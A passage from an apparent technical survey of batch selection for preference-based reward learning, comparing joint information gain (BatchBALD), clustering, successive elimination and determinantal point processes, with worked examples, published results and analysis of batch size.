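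Cleverer estimators run into a related limit. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (2018) proves that a lower bound on mutual information which holds with high confidence for any distribution can only grow with the logarithm of the number of samples. The way out is to assume more about the distribution. Malik, Lahlou and colleagues (2023), in *BatchGFN*, use a Gaussian process, a model in which the unknown function's values at any set of points follow a joint bell curve. If each answer is a number with Gaussian noise of variance σ², the joint gain in bits is

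$$IG = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 \det\big(I + \sigma^{-2}K_b\big),$$

where K_b holds the covariances between the function's values at the b points and I is the identity matrix. This needs no samples and has no ceiling, but it applies to numerical ratings, not to comparisons.

### What the 63% guarantee covers

A score for sets is submodular, or has diminishing returns, if adding an item to a larger set never helps more than adding it to a smaller set contained in it. Joint information gain has this property. Adding a query raises the gain by the entropy of its answer, given the earlier answers, minus the entropy due to noise. The noise term is the same whatever else is in the batch, and the first term cannot rise as the batch grows, because knowing more answers never makes the next one harder to predict on average. For a yes-no taste and answers that are 90% reliable, asking the same question three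 times adds 0.531, then 0.211, then 0.120 bits.

This argument requires the person's errors to be independent. If they aren't, a second observation can give more information than the first. Krause and Guestrin show this with two fair coins and the question of whether they match. Either coin alone gives no information about the answer, but both together determine it.

If a submodular score never falls as the set grows, a theorem by Nemhauser and colleagues guarantees that a greedy batch of b questions reaches at least 1 − (1 − 1/b)^b of the best possible score. This fraction is 75% for a batch of two and 65% for a batch of ten, and it approaches 1 − 1/e, about 63%, as the batch grows. Krause and Guestrin proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a constant fraction above 1 − 1/e unless P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.

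A greedy batch can do almost as badly as its guarantee allows. Suppose a person has four independent tastes and never makes mistakes. Under the current belief, tastes 1 and 3 are 50–50, which makes them worth 1 bit each, and tastes 2 and 4 are 70–30, which makes them worth 0.881 bits each. Each query shows four options covering every combination of two features, so the person's pick reveals two tastes. The pool contains queries about tastes 1 and 2, tastes 3 and 4, and tastes 1 and 3. For a batch of two, greedy selection starts with the query about tastes 1 and 3, which is worth 2 bits. Either remaining query then adds only 0.881 bits, for a total of 2.881. The other two queries together would have given 3.763 bits, so the greedy batch gets 77% of the best value, just above the guaranteed 75%.

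Greedy selection seems to be less of a problem on real pools. Malik and colleagues trained a neural network to sample whole batches with a high joint gain, without building them greedily. On a toy regression problem with a pool of 2,000 points, the network's batches of ten were about as good as BatchBALD's greedy ones.

The guarantee compares one batch with the best batch of the same size under the same belief. It doesn't extend to a series of batches in which later questions depend on earlier answers. It also covers only the information gained, in bits, not the quality of the system's final action. *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2014) shows that the value of information for making decisions isn't submodular, because it can take several observations to justify a change of action, and the first may be worth nothing alone.

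The guarantee also assumes exact scores. If every score may be off by ε bits, the guarantee for a batch of size b drops by up to 2bε bits, which is one bit for a batch of ten and errors of 0.05 bits. Krause and Guestrin's bound implies that, when choosing ten pairs from a pool of 500,000, about 4,100 simulated patterns per step would keep all the scores within 0.05 bits with 99% confidence. They found that fewer were enough in practice. Their bound covers only the error from sampling patterns, not the additional error from having too few posterior samples. Once the estimate reaches its ceiling of log₂ M, the 63% guarantee is relative to the best batch for M imaginary people, which may be a poor batch for the real person.

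### Results on labelled images

Kirsch and colleagues also tested BatchBALD on MNIST without the added copies that had made top-b selection fail. They again started from 20 labelled digits and chose batches of ten, now with 100 posterior samples. Over six runs, the network needed a median of 90 labels to reach 90% accuracy with joint selection and 120 with top-b selection. To reach 95%, it needed 200 and 250. For 90% accuracy, the middle half of the runs needed 70 to 110 labels with joint selection and 120 to 170 with top-b selection, so the difference is unlikely to be luck. Jointly selected batches of ten did almost as well as choosing one image at a time, and took much less time because the network needed less retraining.

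The advantage was smaller on CINIC-10, a large set of photographs in ten classes. Joint selection reached 59% accuracy after 1,170 labels and top-b selection after 1,330. Joint selection was more accurate only after about 500 labels.

In a later comparison, Rubashevskii and colleagues found that BatchBALD did no better than top-b selection on pictures of clothing, and that two randomised methods beat both. One of these methods, which Kirsch, Farquhar and colleagues had proposed, draws the batch at random, with probabilities proportional to a power of each item's individual score. On digits with added copies, it nearly matched BatchBALD at the speed of top-b selection, and with the best choice of power it beat BatchBALD. But *Batch Bayesian Active Learning with Partial Batch Label Sampling* (2025) points out that the best values for such settings vary from one dataset to another, and that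 a project which collects its data only once cannot tune them.

These results are indirect evidence for comparisons. An image label has ten or more possible values and very little noise, whereas a comparison has two possible answers and a lot of noise. The exact calculation therefore takes much less computation for comparisons, but repeats are also less wasteful, so joint selection may have less of an advantage.

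### Should a good batch avoid repeats?

BatchBALD picks repeats where answers are noisy, and Ober and colleagues attribute this to a confusion between two kinds of uncertainty. More data can remove epistemic uncertainty, which is about the unknown function, but not aleatoric uncertainty, which is the noise in the answers. In their view, the noise inflates the joint entropy and hides the overlap between similar points.

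I don't think that diagnosis is right.

The score subtracts the noise, and *ConBatch-BAL* (2025) explains that the remainder measures only epistemic uncertainty. Repeating a question at a noisy point scores well because a single noisy answer leaves most of the epistemic uncertainty in place.

Work on noisy experiments supports the repeats. In *Replication or exploration?*, Binois, Huang and colleagues (2017) studied when to rerun a noisy computer simulation with the same inputs and when to try new ones. They derived a noise level above which a rerun is the better choice. In their illustration with five existing points, the best sixth point was a repeat of the second under one noise curve and a new location under a lower curve. They judged choices by prediction accuracy over the whole range of inputs, so repeats can help even when the goal is prediction rather than information as such.

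Labelling studies also support repeating questions. *ActiveLab* (2023) reports that a method free to request second labels from other annotators matched or beat one that only labelled new examples, and that its advantage grew as the annotators got noisier. *Deep Active Re-Labeling* (2026) shows mathematically that repeated labelling lowers the effective error rate, but its model leaves out correlated mistakes. These matter for preferences because people may copy their earlier answers. If several annotators share roughly the same tastes, it's safer to send the repeat to a different one. BatchBALD as published removes each chosen item from the pool, so the designer must change it to allow repeats.

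The remedy that Ober and colleagues propose is to ignore the answers and look at the predicted probabilities. For pairwise queries, let pᵢ(w) be the chance that a person with weights w picks option A in query i. Their score is, up to a constant factor,

$$\log \det C, \qquad C_{ij} = \mathrm{Cov}_w\big(p_i(w),\, p_j(w)\big).$$

The determinant is large when the probabilities vary a lot across the belief and vary independently of each other. For two queries, it is the product of their variances minus the square of their covariance. Repeating a query exactly makes the determinant zero, so the score falls to minus infinity no matter how noisy the answers are.

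This penalizes repeats too heavily. If a person answers a question about a yes-no taste with 90% reliability, repeating it would add 0.211 bits. A question about a different taste, answered with 51% reliability, would add only 0.0003 bits. But the determinant is 0 with the repeat and 0.000016 with the new question, so maximizing it selects the new question.

Their experiment with photographs can't settle the matter. They started with 50 labelled photographs from CIFAR-10 and ran each method five times. Their score beat BatchBALD in batches of 10 and 50, in much less time. But each photograph has one stored label, so asking about it again would return the same answer and could never help. Their score also did slightly better when choosing one photograph at a time, where there is no batch to diversify, so part of its advantage must come from something other than diversifying the batch.

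The determinant does have a practical advantage in large batches. Its computation grows with b² rather than with the number of answer patterns, and the estimate only fails when b reaches M, because the covariance matrix then becomes singular. Ober and colleagues fix this by blending the matrix with a simpler one. With 100 samples, the joint gain cannot exceed 6.6 bits, while the determinant can still give different scores to different batches of 50.

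### Correcting for overlap in pairs

In 2023, Kirsch and Rubashevskii and colleagues independently proposed a cheaper approximation to the joint gain. It subtracts from each candidate's individual gain its overlap with every query already in the batch:

$$\text{score}(Q) = IG(Q) - \sum_{j \in \text{batch}} I(a; a_j).$$

Each overlap involves only two answers, so a pair of comparisons has four answer patterns to check, whatever the size of the batch. Kirsch measured 2 minutes for a batch of ten digits, compared with 30 minutes for BatchBALD, with similar accuracy. Rubashevskii and colleagues measured 18 seconds compared with 269 seconds for ten images, and 20 seconds compared with 839 seconds for twenty.

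Their version computes the overlap between every two queries in the pool, which means 125 billion pairs for a pool of 500,000. A greedy search only needs the overlaps between the candidates and the queries already chosen, which is fewer than 5 million pairs for a batch of ten.

Anyone implementing the formula from Rubashevskii and colleagues should also check the sum, which, as printed, counts each pair twice. For the repeated question in the two-taste example, subtracting the overlap once gives the correct joint gain of 0.742 bits, but subtracting it twice gives 0.422 bits, which is less than the 0.531 bits from asking the question once.

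The approximation also avoids the log₂ M ceiling, because it sums small quantities that are each well below it. To catch the errors that pairwise corrections cause in larger batches, Kirsch suggests also computing the overlaps among triples and ending the batch when the two versions of the score diverge. The exact calculation is feasible for ten pairwise comparisons, so the approximation is more useful for rankings. Two rankings of four options have 576 joint patterns, and ten such rankings have 63 trillion.

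## Selecting a batch by diversity rules: clustering, elimination and determinantal point processes

Joint selection computes how much the answers in a batch overlap. Diversity rules take less computation and use only the distances between questions. If two comparisons have very different difference vectors, their answers will probably provide different information, so a batch that covers the space of difference vectors widely should contain little redundancy. This assumption is reasonable and has worked well in simulations, but distance doesn't always predict redundancy.

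### The shared recipe

Bıyık and Sadigh described the procedure in 2018, and Biyik and colleagues kept it in 2024. The steps for a batch of ten are as follows.

1. Score every pair in a pool of 500,000 on its own.
2. Keep the 20b pairs with the highest scores, here 200, and ignore the rest for this round.
3. From those 200, choose ten whose difference vectors lie well apart.
4. Put the ten to the person, update the belief, and go back to the full pool for the next batch.

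The 2018 version scored pairs by volume removal. By 2024 the flaw in that score was known, and the newer version uses information gain.

Step 3 needs a shortcut because even the short list gives too many possible batches to score them all. There are about 2.25 × 10¹⁶ ways to choose 10 queries from 200, so a computer that scored a million batches a second would take about 700 years.

The cut in step 2 removes uninformative questions, which a rule based only on distance would pick. But the cut is itself top-b selection with a larger b, so near-copies of the best question can fill the whole list, leaving no different questions for any rule in step 3 to select. Checking how widely the 200 remaining questions are spread would reveal this problem before the batch is used.

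### Medoids, boundary medoids and successive elimination

To compare the three simplest rules for step 3, suppose six queries remain after the cut, their difference vectors are identical except in one feature, and the batch holds two queries.

| Query | Position on the remaining feature | Score (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| U | 0 | 0.52 |
| V | 0.10 | 0.48 |
| W | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| X | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| Y | 0.88 | 0.45 |
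| Z | 1 | 0.50 |

Top-b selection takes W and U, which are fairly close together.

Medoid selection groups the queries into b clusters and takes the most central member of each. The program picks b queries as provisional centres (medoids), assigns every other query to its nearest centre, and replaces each centre with the member that has the smallest average distance to the rest of its cluster. It repeats the assignment and replacement steps until nothing changes. In the example, the clusters are {U, V, W} and {X, Y, Z}, and the batch is V and Y. The better-known k-means algorithm uses each cluster's average position instead, but there may be no pair of robot movements with that difference vector, and therefore no query to ask.

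Medoid selection ignores the scores after the cut. It picks V and Y, two of the three lowest-scoring queries on the list. Being at the centre of a cluster doesn't make a question better, and the medoids of neighbouring clusters can still be quite close to each other.

Boundary medoid selection is meant to spread the batch out. It first finds the convex hull of the difference vectors, the smallest convex shape that contains them all, and discards every query in the interior. It then clusters the remaining queries and takes the medoids. On a line, the boundary is the two end points, so the batch is U and Z. The method needs enough features that many queries lie on the boundary. With only two features, the hull may have too few corners to fill the batch. The description of *APReL* adds that finding the boundary is not always efficient, and that the method requires queries that can be placed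 in an ordinary Euclidean space.

Successive elimination brings the scores back in. It finds the two closest queries on the list, deletes the one with the lower score, and repeats until b queries remain. In the example:

1. U and V are the closest, at 0.10, and V has the lower score, so V goes.
2. Y and Z are 0.12 apart. Y goes.
3. U and W are 0.28 apart. U goes.
4. X and Z are 0.30 apart. X goes.

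That leaves W and Z, each the best query in its neighbourhood. For a real list of 200, the program makes 190 deletions, which takes almost no time, and there is nothing to tune.

The rule uses only the order of the scores, so it eliminates a query that scores 0.001 bits below its neighbour just as it eliminates one that scores 0.2 bits below. It also keeps any shortlisted query that is far from all the others, however low its score.

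Bıyık and Sadigh describe the aim of all these rules as choosing b points with the largest average distance between them, an NP-hard problem called max-sum diversification. I would not take that description too literally, because average distance is the wrong target. Of the six queries, the four with the largest average distance are U, V, Y and Z, which are two near-copies at each end. Successive elimination chooses better batches than maximising average distance would give, because it always acts on the closest pair, where the redundancy is.

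### Determinantal point processes

A determinantal point process (DPP) is a probability distribution over sets that gives higher probability to sets of dissimilar items. Bıyık and Sadigh noticed that successive elimination resembles a Matérn process, which scatters points randomly but never too close together, and suggested trying DPPs next. *Batch Active Learning Using Determinantal Point Processes* (Bıyık, Anari and colleagues, 2019) used DPPs to select batches, and the 2024 paper developed the method for preferences.

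The method needs a similarity between every two queries on the short list. The usual choice is a Gaussian function of the distance between their difference vectors,

$$S_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert \psi_i - \psi_j \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

which is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The kernel width σ sets how fast it falls. At a distance of σ the similarity is 0.61, and at 2σ it is 0.14.

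The similarities and the individual scores q then go into a matrix, the kernel of the DPP:

$$L_{ij} = q_i^{\gamma}\, S_{ij}\, q_j^{\gamma}.$$

The exponent γ controls how much the scores count. The probability of a batch B is proportional to the determinant of L_B, the submatrix of L with the rows and columns for the queries in B. A DPP restricted to batches of a fixed size b is called a k-DPP.

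The determinant has a geometric meaning. Picture each query as an arrow whose length is its score (raised to the power γ) and whose angle to every other arrow depends on their similarity, so that similar queries point in nearly the same direction. The determinant is the squared volume of the box that the arrows span. For two queries it is

$$\det L_{\{i,j\}} = q_i^{2\gamma}\, q_j^{2\gamma}\, (1 - S_{ij}^2).$$

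Two long arrows span a large area when they are at right angles but almost none when they nearly coincide, so high scores alone can't make up for two questions being nearly the same.

### Finding the most probable batch

A DPP is a distribution, so a batch can be drawn from it at random. Biyik and colleagues instead look for the most probable batch, because it is quicker to approximate than a random draw. In the 2019 experiments on a synthetic classification problem, the two approaches reached very similar accuracy.

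Finding the most probable batch exactly is NP-hard, so the program builds it greedily, much as greedy joint selection does. The highest-scoring query goes in first. After that, adding query j to a batch B multiplies the determinant by

$$q_j^{2\gamma}\left(1 - s_j^{\top} S_B^{-1} s_j\right),$$

where s_j lists the similarities between j and the queries already chosen, and S_B holds the similarities among those. The program adds the query with the largest multiplier and repeats. The bracket is the squared length of the part of the new arrow (scaled to length 1) that points in a new direction.

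In statistics, the same bracket is the uncertainty that remains about an unknown function at point j after someone has measured the function without error at the points in B. A DPP therefore scores a batch roughly as if people never made mistakes when answering.

The known guarantee for the greedy search is weak. Its determinant is within a factor of about b^{O(b)} of the best, which for a batch of ten queries can mean a factor in the billions. In 2019, Bıyık and colleagues proposed maximum coordinate rounding, a search that guarantees a factor of e^b, or about 22,000 for a batch of ten. They tried both searches on 200 random points in a square, 100 times each for batches of 3 and of 20. The new search did at least as well as the greedy one in 93% of the runs with batches of 3 and 97% of those with batches of 20. They still used the greedy search in their main experiments because it's much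 faster. Both guarantees apply only to the determinant, not to the information gained in bits.

A separate guarantee does concern learning, but it is also of little use. Bıyık and Sadigh proved, under idealised assumptions, that top-b selection and successive elimination remove at least a fraction 1 − ε of the volume that the best adaptive strategy would remove, after b·ln(1/ε) times as many queries. The 2019 paper extends this to greedy DPP batches. Reaching 90% of that volume with batches of ten could therefore take up to 23 times as many queries. The proof relies only on the single best query always being in the batch, and includes no contribution from the other nine. The guarantee also covers top-b selection, so it gives no reason to prefer a diverse batch.

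### What the width and the exponent do

Take the earlier example with two tastes, in which queries 1 and 2 each score 0.531 bits and query 3 scores 0.278. Let the exponent be 1, let queries 1 and 3 have a similarity of 0.1, and leave the similarity s of queries 1 and 2 open for now. The two determinants are

$$\det L_{\{1,2\}} = 0.531^4\,(1 - s^2) = 0.0795\,(1 - s^2),$$

$$\det L_{\{1,3\}} = 0.531^2 \times 0.278^2 \times (1 - 0.1^2) = 0.0216.$$

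The DPP picks the diverse pair only if 1 − s² is below 0.271, so the similarity s must be above about 0.85. With a Gaussian kernel, this requires the difference vectors of queries 1 and 2 to lie within 0.56σ of each other. Even at a similarity of 0.8, the DPP still picks the two queries about the same taste.

The width decides which side of that line a pair falls on. Suppose the difference vectors of queries 1 and 2 are 0.5 apart and those of queries 1 and 3 are 2.15 apart:

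| Kernel width σ | Similarity of 1 and 2 | Similarity of 1 and 3 | Determinant for 1 and 2 | Determinant for 1 and 3 | Batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.607 | 0.0001 | 0.0503 | 0.0218 | 1 and 2 |
| 1 | 0.882 | 0.1 | 0.0176 | 0.0216 | 1 and 3 |
| 2 | 0.969 | 0.562 | 0.0048 | 0.0149 | 1 and 3 |

The questions and the person are the same in every row. With a very narrow kernel, the similarities between different questions vanish, so the determinant becomes a product of squared scores and the DPP reduces to top-b selection. As the kernel widens, the distance between questions matters more.

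Joint information has no width to tune, because the belief and the response model determine how much information the answers share. If queries 1 and 3 have unrelated answers, the diverse pair is better whenever the answers to queries 1 and 2 share more than 0.531 − 0.278 = 0.253 bits. No single width reproduces that threshold for every pair of queries.

The exponent moves the line as well. With γ = 0 the scores drop out, and queries 1 and 3 win as soon as s exceeds 0.1. With γ = 4, s has to exceed 0.997. (The papers also carry a second exponent, α, which strengthens the push for diversity. For finding the most probable batch only the ratio γ/α matters, so a designer can set α to 1 and forget it.)

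In practice the exponent seems to matter much less than this suggests. In 2019, Bıyık and colleagues tuned it on four simulated tasks, with 100 random reward functions for each, and settled on 1, 1, 4 and 0. They report that it had little effect and that the best value was hard to pick. This is probably because only the 200 top-scoring queries are kept, and their scores are likely to be nearly equal. If an unrelated query scores 1% below a query that resembles one already in the batch, then with γ = 1 the unrelated query ranks higher once that resemblance exceeds 0.14. After such a cut the DPP mostly spreads points out, and its selection depends mostly on the width. The 2024 experiments fixed the exponent at 1.

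As a rule of thumb, both papers set the width σ to the expected distance between the two closest of b points scattered at random in a cube with sides of length 1 and one dimension per feature. With ten queries and four features, this is roughly a quarter of a feature's range. In the example above, the DPP would then drop query 1 or query 2 only if they were within about 0.15 of each other.

The rule assumes that every feature runs from 0 to 1. If speed is in kilometres per hour and heading is in radians, speed dominates every distance, and the batch will be diverse in speed and little else. Medoid selection and elimination have the same problem. *Diversity-Aware Active Learning Builds Materials Datasets for Current and Future Objectives* (2026), which applies the same approach in materials science, standardises the features and then rescales them to a common range before computing similarities.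 This is also a sensible default for preferences, although a common range doesn't mean people care equally about each feature.

*Batch Bayesian Active Learning with Partial Batch Label Sampling* objects that nobody can tune such settings on data collected only once. This objection is weaker for preferences, because a designer can draw random reward functions, simulate the answers, and tune the width and exponent before asking real people any questions. The 2019 study chose its exponents this way. The quality of the tuning depends on how closely the simulated answers match those of real people.

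### Where distance and information disagree

A DPP gives zero probability to any batch containing an exact repeat, because two queries with the same difference vector have a similarity of 1, which makes the determinant zero whatever the width, the exponent or the scores. This is a defect, since the repeat in the two-taste example was worth 0.211 bits. The covariance determinant of Ober and colleagues has the same defect.

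A simple fix is to add a small constant λ to the diagonal of S, as if each answer contained some noise. With an exponent of 1 and answers that are 90% reliable, λ = 0.09 makes an exact repeat as attractive as an unrelated query worth 0.211 bits, which matches the repeat's value under the joint gain. At 75% reliability, the right constant is 0.53. The fix therefore works only if the designer has some idea how noisy the answers are and chosen queries stay in the pool.

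Swapped pairs cause the opposite trouble. "A or B?" has the difference vector ψ and "B or A?" has −ψ. They are the same question, but they lie 2‖ψ‖ apart, and the Gaussian kernel gives them a similarity of

$$\exp\left(-\frac{2\lVert\psi\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

The kernel similarity between a difference vector and its mirror image is 0.135 when the vector's length equals the kernel width, and 0.0003 when it is twice the kernel width. The DPP therefore treats the two as almost unrelated and can readily select both. Boundary medoid selection is arguably worse, because a vector and its mirror image tend to sit on opposite sides of the hull.

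Removing exact duplicates from the pool isn't enough to prevent this. When a program pairs up random robot movements, as Biyik and colleagues did, the order within each pair is random. Every cluster of informative difference vectors therefore has an equally informative mirror image on the other side of the origin. In the worst case, half of a batch that looks diverse repeats the other half with the two movements in each question swapped.

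For medoids and elimination, the fix is to measure the distance from ψᵢ to both ψⱼ and −ψⱼ and keep the shorter one. For a DPP it is safer to add the two similarities,

$$S'_{ij} \propto \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert\psi_i-\psi_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right) + \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert\psi_i+\psi_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

and rescale so that each query has a similarity of 1 to itself. The sum is still a valid kernel (its determinants never go negative), which the version with the shorter distance does not guarantee.

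A third mismatch develops as the system learns. The scores change with the system's belief, but the similarities depend only on the features and stay fixed. Suppose that after 30 answers the system has learned that a driver doesn't care about lane position. Two queries that differ only in lane position are now repeats, but their difference vectors are as far apart as they were at the start, so every distance-based rule still treats them as different questions.

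A designer using determinants can avoid both the swap problem and the lane problem by computing similarity from the posterior samples, for example as the covariance between two queries' choice probabilities, which Ober and colleagues use. Swapping the sides turns a probability p into 1 − p, which is perfectly negatively correlated with p, so the determinant is zero, as it should be for a person who answers without noise. Two queries that differ only in a feature nobody cares about have the same choice probability under every sample, so the determinant is again zero. However, this method already requires much of the computation needed for a joint score.

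### The simulations of 2018 to 2024

The first evidence for these methods was limited. Bıyık and Sadigh ran each method ten times on a simple linear system with a simulated person who made mistakes. All three diversity rules beat top-b selection (p < 0.05), and successive elimination beat medoids. The other differences were not significant at the 5% level. They also tested five tasks with users who made no mistakes. Successive elimination did best on two of them, one with a toy car that has to climb a hill and one with a robot that tosses an object into a basket. On the other three, the methods were hard to tell apart.

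In 2019, Bıyık and colleagues compared a DPP with those four methods on four tasks, using pools of 100,000 pairs and volume-removal scores. After 30 questions, the DPP had learned the reward weights significantly better than each of the other methods on every task, except that it tied with successive elimination in the linear system.

The largest comparison, from 2024, used five tasks: a robot arm reaching for an object (Fetch), the driving simulator, the tossing robot, a spacecraft landing on the moon (Lunar Lander) and a swimming robot. Every method was tested on the same 100 simulated people per task, so the tests could compare results person by person. The system asked 60 questions in batches of ten, or 90 for Lunar Lander, which has six features while the other tasks have three or four. The comparison measured alignment over the whole course of learning. Alignment is the cosine of the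 angle between the true and the learned weight vectors, so it is 1 when the two point in the same direction.

| Method | Use of scores after the cut | Settings to choose | Overall rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPP, most probable batch | In the kernel | Width and exponent | 1 |
| Successive elimination | To decide between neighbours | None | 2 |
| Joint information, simulated annealing | Replaced by the joint score | Running time | 3 |
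| Boundary medoids | None | None | 4 |
| Medoids | None | None | 5 |
| Top-b selection | The only criterion | None | 6 |

The DPP beat every other method in four of the five tasks (p < 0.005), and successive elimination was best in the fifth, Lunar Lander. Perhaps the rule of thumb for the width suits that task less well, which wouldn't affect elimination because it has no width, but that's a guess. Successive elimination beat both medoid methods and top-b selection in all five tasks. The medoid methods beat top-b selection in every task except Lunar Lander, where the results were about equal.

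With 100 people per task and results this consistent, the order of the distance-based methods is fairly secure for problems of this kind. I'm much less convinced by the third row. The other methods are meant to approximate joint information, so if the search had found the best batch by that measure, it would be odd for it to finish behind two shortcuts. Simulated annealing starts from some batch and makes random changes. At first it accepts some changes that lower the score, but it accepts fewer as it goes on. Given enough time, it can find very good batches. Biyik and colleagues stopped it after as much time as their own slowest method needed, arguing that a long search would defeat the purpose of batching.

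That is fair as a comparison of running times, but greedy joint selection, which Kirsch and colleagues had published as BatchBALD in 2019, would have been a stronger baseline. With the study's 200 pairs and 1,000 posterior samples, selecting a batch of ten greedily takes about 4 × 10⁸ multiplications, or roughly a second on an ordinary processor. The published result therefore shows that a DPP beats a brief random search for the joint optimum, but not whether it beats BatchBALD.

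The simulated people also suited the DPP. They never made mistakes, so repeating a question gave no new information, and the DPP lost nothing by forbidding repeats. The learning system, however, assumed noisy answers, so a joint score computed under that assumption overvalued repeats. Real people do make mistakes, which could shift the balance towards the joint score. On the other hand, swapped pairs should have handicapped the distance-based methods but not the annealing, and two of the distance-based methods still finished ahead of the annealing overall.

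Every simulated person's reward was also linear in hand-picked features available to the learning system, which is the most favourable case for measuring diversity by difference vectors. With a neural network as the reward model, two pairs with the same feature difference can still be different questions.

### Ten people and one method

The 2024 paper also reports a study with real people, which used successive elimination with volume-removal scores. Ten participants aged 18 to 53, all new to the tasks, each answered 150 questions about the driving simulator and 150 about the tossing robot, in batches of ten. For driving, they were told to aim for safety and efficiency. For tossing, they could choose either of two baskets as the target.

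The learned driving preferences were mostly alike, except that one person preferred hitting the other car to leaving the road, and another counted some collisions as near misses and accepted them to go faster. In the tossing task, the system learned which basket each person preferred, but it was less certain about people who had trouble judging throws that landed between the two. The researchers judged by inspection that about 70 answers were enough for sensible driving and about 100 for tossing.

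Successive elimination works with people who hesitate and make mistakes. But the study didn't compare it with any other method, not even random questions, so it can't show that spreading out the batch saved participants effort. No study in this area has yet tested a DPP with people.

### Software, and tests since then

*APReL*, the Python library from the same group, includes all five batch methods: top-b selection (called "greedy"), medoids, boundary medoids, successive elimination and the DPP. A user supplies a simulated environment and a function that turns each movement into a list of features. The batch methods work with several single-query scores, including information gain, volume removal and a regret score meant for finding the best behaviour quickly. They also take the distance measure as an input, so the correction for swapped pairs needs only a small change. The published list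 of batch methods doesn't include greedy joint selection, but users can extend the batch generator, which is a separate module.

For pairs in batches of about ten, I would try greedy joint selection first, since the exact calculation takes little compute and has no width to set. Successive elimination is a good fallback and needs only a few lines of code. A DPP makes more sense for batches too large to distinguish by joint score, provided someone has tuned the width in simulation and handled the swapped pairs.

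That advice rests on the arithmetic more than on experiments, because no published test seems to have put a DPP against greedy joint selection on preference data. The nearest is by Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, who compared eight ways of choosing comparisons for training a language model's reward model, with other reward models standing in for the human annotators. BatchBALD was one of the eight, and a DPP was not. The winner was D-optimal design, which also maximises a determinant, but a different one. It adds up a matrix for each query,

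$$\sum_{i \in B} p_i(1-p_i)\, \psi_i \psi_i^{\top},$$

where pᵢ is the predicted chance that the person picks the first option, and chooses the batch with the largest determinant of the sum. The product ψψᵀ is the same for ψ and −ψ, so a swapped pair counts as the repeat that it is. A repeat adds its matrix a second time, which is still worth something. D-optimal design thus avoids both of the errors that a DPP with a Gaussian kernel makes. The batches in that comparison held 125 to 1,000 queries, however, far beyond the size at which BatchBALD can list all the answer patterns, so its defeat there says little about batches of ten.

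DPPs also do fairly well outside preference learning. *Determinantal point process sampling for bioacoustic active learning* (2026) tests one on choosing animal recordings for experts to label, with a budget of 500 labels and five runs for each of four datasets. The average score over the course of learning was 0.50 with the DPP step and 0.46 without it. Almost all of the benefit came from two datasets, where the DPP step raised the score by more than 0.06. On another, it raised the score by only 0.002.

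## Choosing the batch size

The selection methods so far take the batch size b as given. Larger batches mean fewer pauses, but the last question in a batch can't be chosen using the answer to the first. The size of this disadvantage depends on what the questions are about and how noisy the answers are.

### What a batch gives up

Suppose a passenger accepts any speed up to a personal limit, which is equally likely to be any of 16 levels. Each comparison reveals whether the limit is above or below a chosen cut point. The passenger always answers correctly.

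Four questions asked one at a time are always enough to find the limit. They narrow the 16 levels to 8, then 4, then 2, then 1, for a total of 4 bits. Four questions chosen in advance can divide the scale into only five groups, and the best division, with groups of 3, 3, 3, 3 and 4 levels, gives 2.31 bits. Two rounds of two questions give about 3.13 bits on average. The first two questions divide the scale into groups of 5, 5 and 6 levels, and the next two divide whichever group contains the limit.

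The difference is larger if the system has to find the limit for certain:

| Rounds | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 15 |
| 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 |

Most of the benefit comes from having a second round at all.

Now suppose that the four questions concern four independent yes-no tastes. They give 4 bits whether the system asks them together or in turn, because no answer changes which question is worth asking next. In general, if the first question has answer a, the cost of fixing the second question in advance is

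$$\mathbb{E}_a\Big[\max_Q IG(Q \mid a)\Big] - \max_Q \mathbb{E}_a\big[IG(Q \mid a)\big],$$

where IG(Q | a) is the gain from Q once a is known. The cost is zero if the same question is best after every answer. In the speed example, the best second cut is in the lower half after one answer and in the upper half after the other. A cut fixed in advance is useless half the time, so it yields 0.5 bits instead of 1.

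Noise reduces this cost. Take a limit with only four possible levels and two questions to find it:

| Reliability of each answer | Two questions in sequence (bits) | Best pair asked together (bits) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 1.5 | 25% |
| 90% | 1.057 | 0.852 | 19% |
| 75% | 0.366 | 0.332 | 9% |
| 60% | 0.057 | 0.057 | 0% |

When answers are 60% reliable, one answer shifts the belief so little that the best second question is the middle cut again, whatever the first answer was. Waiting for the first answer before choosing the second question therefore gains nothing.

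Early in learning, the plausible reward functions differ widely, so an answer can change which questions are most useful to ask next. Later, they differ only by small reward gaps and the answers barely distinguish them, so large batches do little harm.

### What a batch saves

With batches, the system updates its belief once every b answers. This saves the most time when updates are slow, as they can be with Gaussian processes or neural networks. Several people can also answer at the same time if their preferences are similar enough to share one reward function.

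The person also waits less. Biyik and colleagues measured the average time to generate one query in their simulated tasks:

| Task | One at a time (seconds) | In batches of ten (seconds per query) |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 36 | about 3 |
| Tossing | 46 | about 3 |
| Lunar Lander | 69 | about 3 |
| Swimmer | 146 | about 3 |

On the fifth task, the robot arm, the one-at-a-time method could not produce queries in a reasonable time. The batch times are averages per question, so the person still waits about 30 seconds, but only once every ten questions.

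The two columns aren't directly comparable, because the one-at-a-time method searched a continuous space of possible movements, while the batch methods scored a fixed pool of 500,000 pairs. Biyik and colleagues acknowledge the bias but argue that the one-at-a-time method would still be slow with a pool, because it would have to redraw its posterior samples and rescore every pair after each answer.

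A rough estimate supports using batches for some tasks. If most of the 30 seconds is spent on sampling and scoring, choosing a single query from the pool would also take about 30 seconds. For driving, that is only slightly less than 36 seconds, so nearly all the saving comes from batching. For the swimmer, choosing from the pool without batching would cut the wait from 146 seconds to about 30.

They also plotted learning against computing time for the first four minutes, and the determinantal method was well ahead. At these speeds, a system can generate about six driving queries in four minutes one at a time, or 80 in batches. But this comparison counts only computing time, and the advantage shrinks once people need several seconds to watch and compare two clips. Faster hardware shrinks it further, and a system can also prepare the next query for each of the two possible answers while the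 person is thinking.

### Experiments on batch size

Biyik and colleagues ran the determinantal method on the driving task with several batch sizes, using 100 random reward functions for each. They report that larger batches take less time per query but need more queries to learn the same amount. If the simulated people made no mistakes, as in the main comparison, larger batches probably need fewer extra queries with real people than this result suggests.

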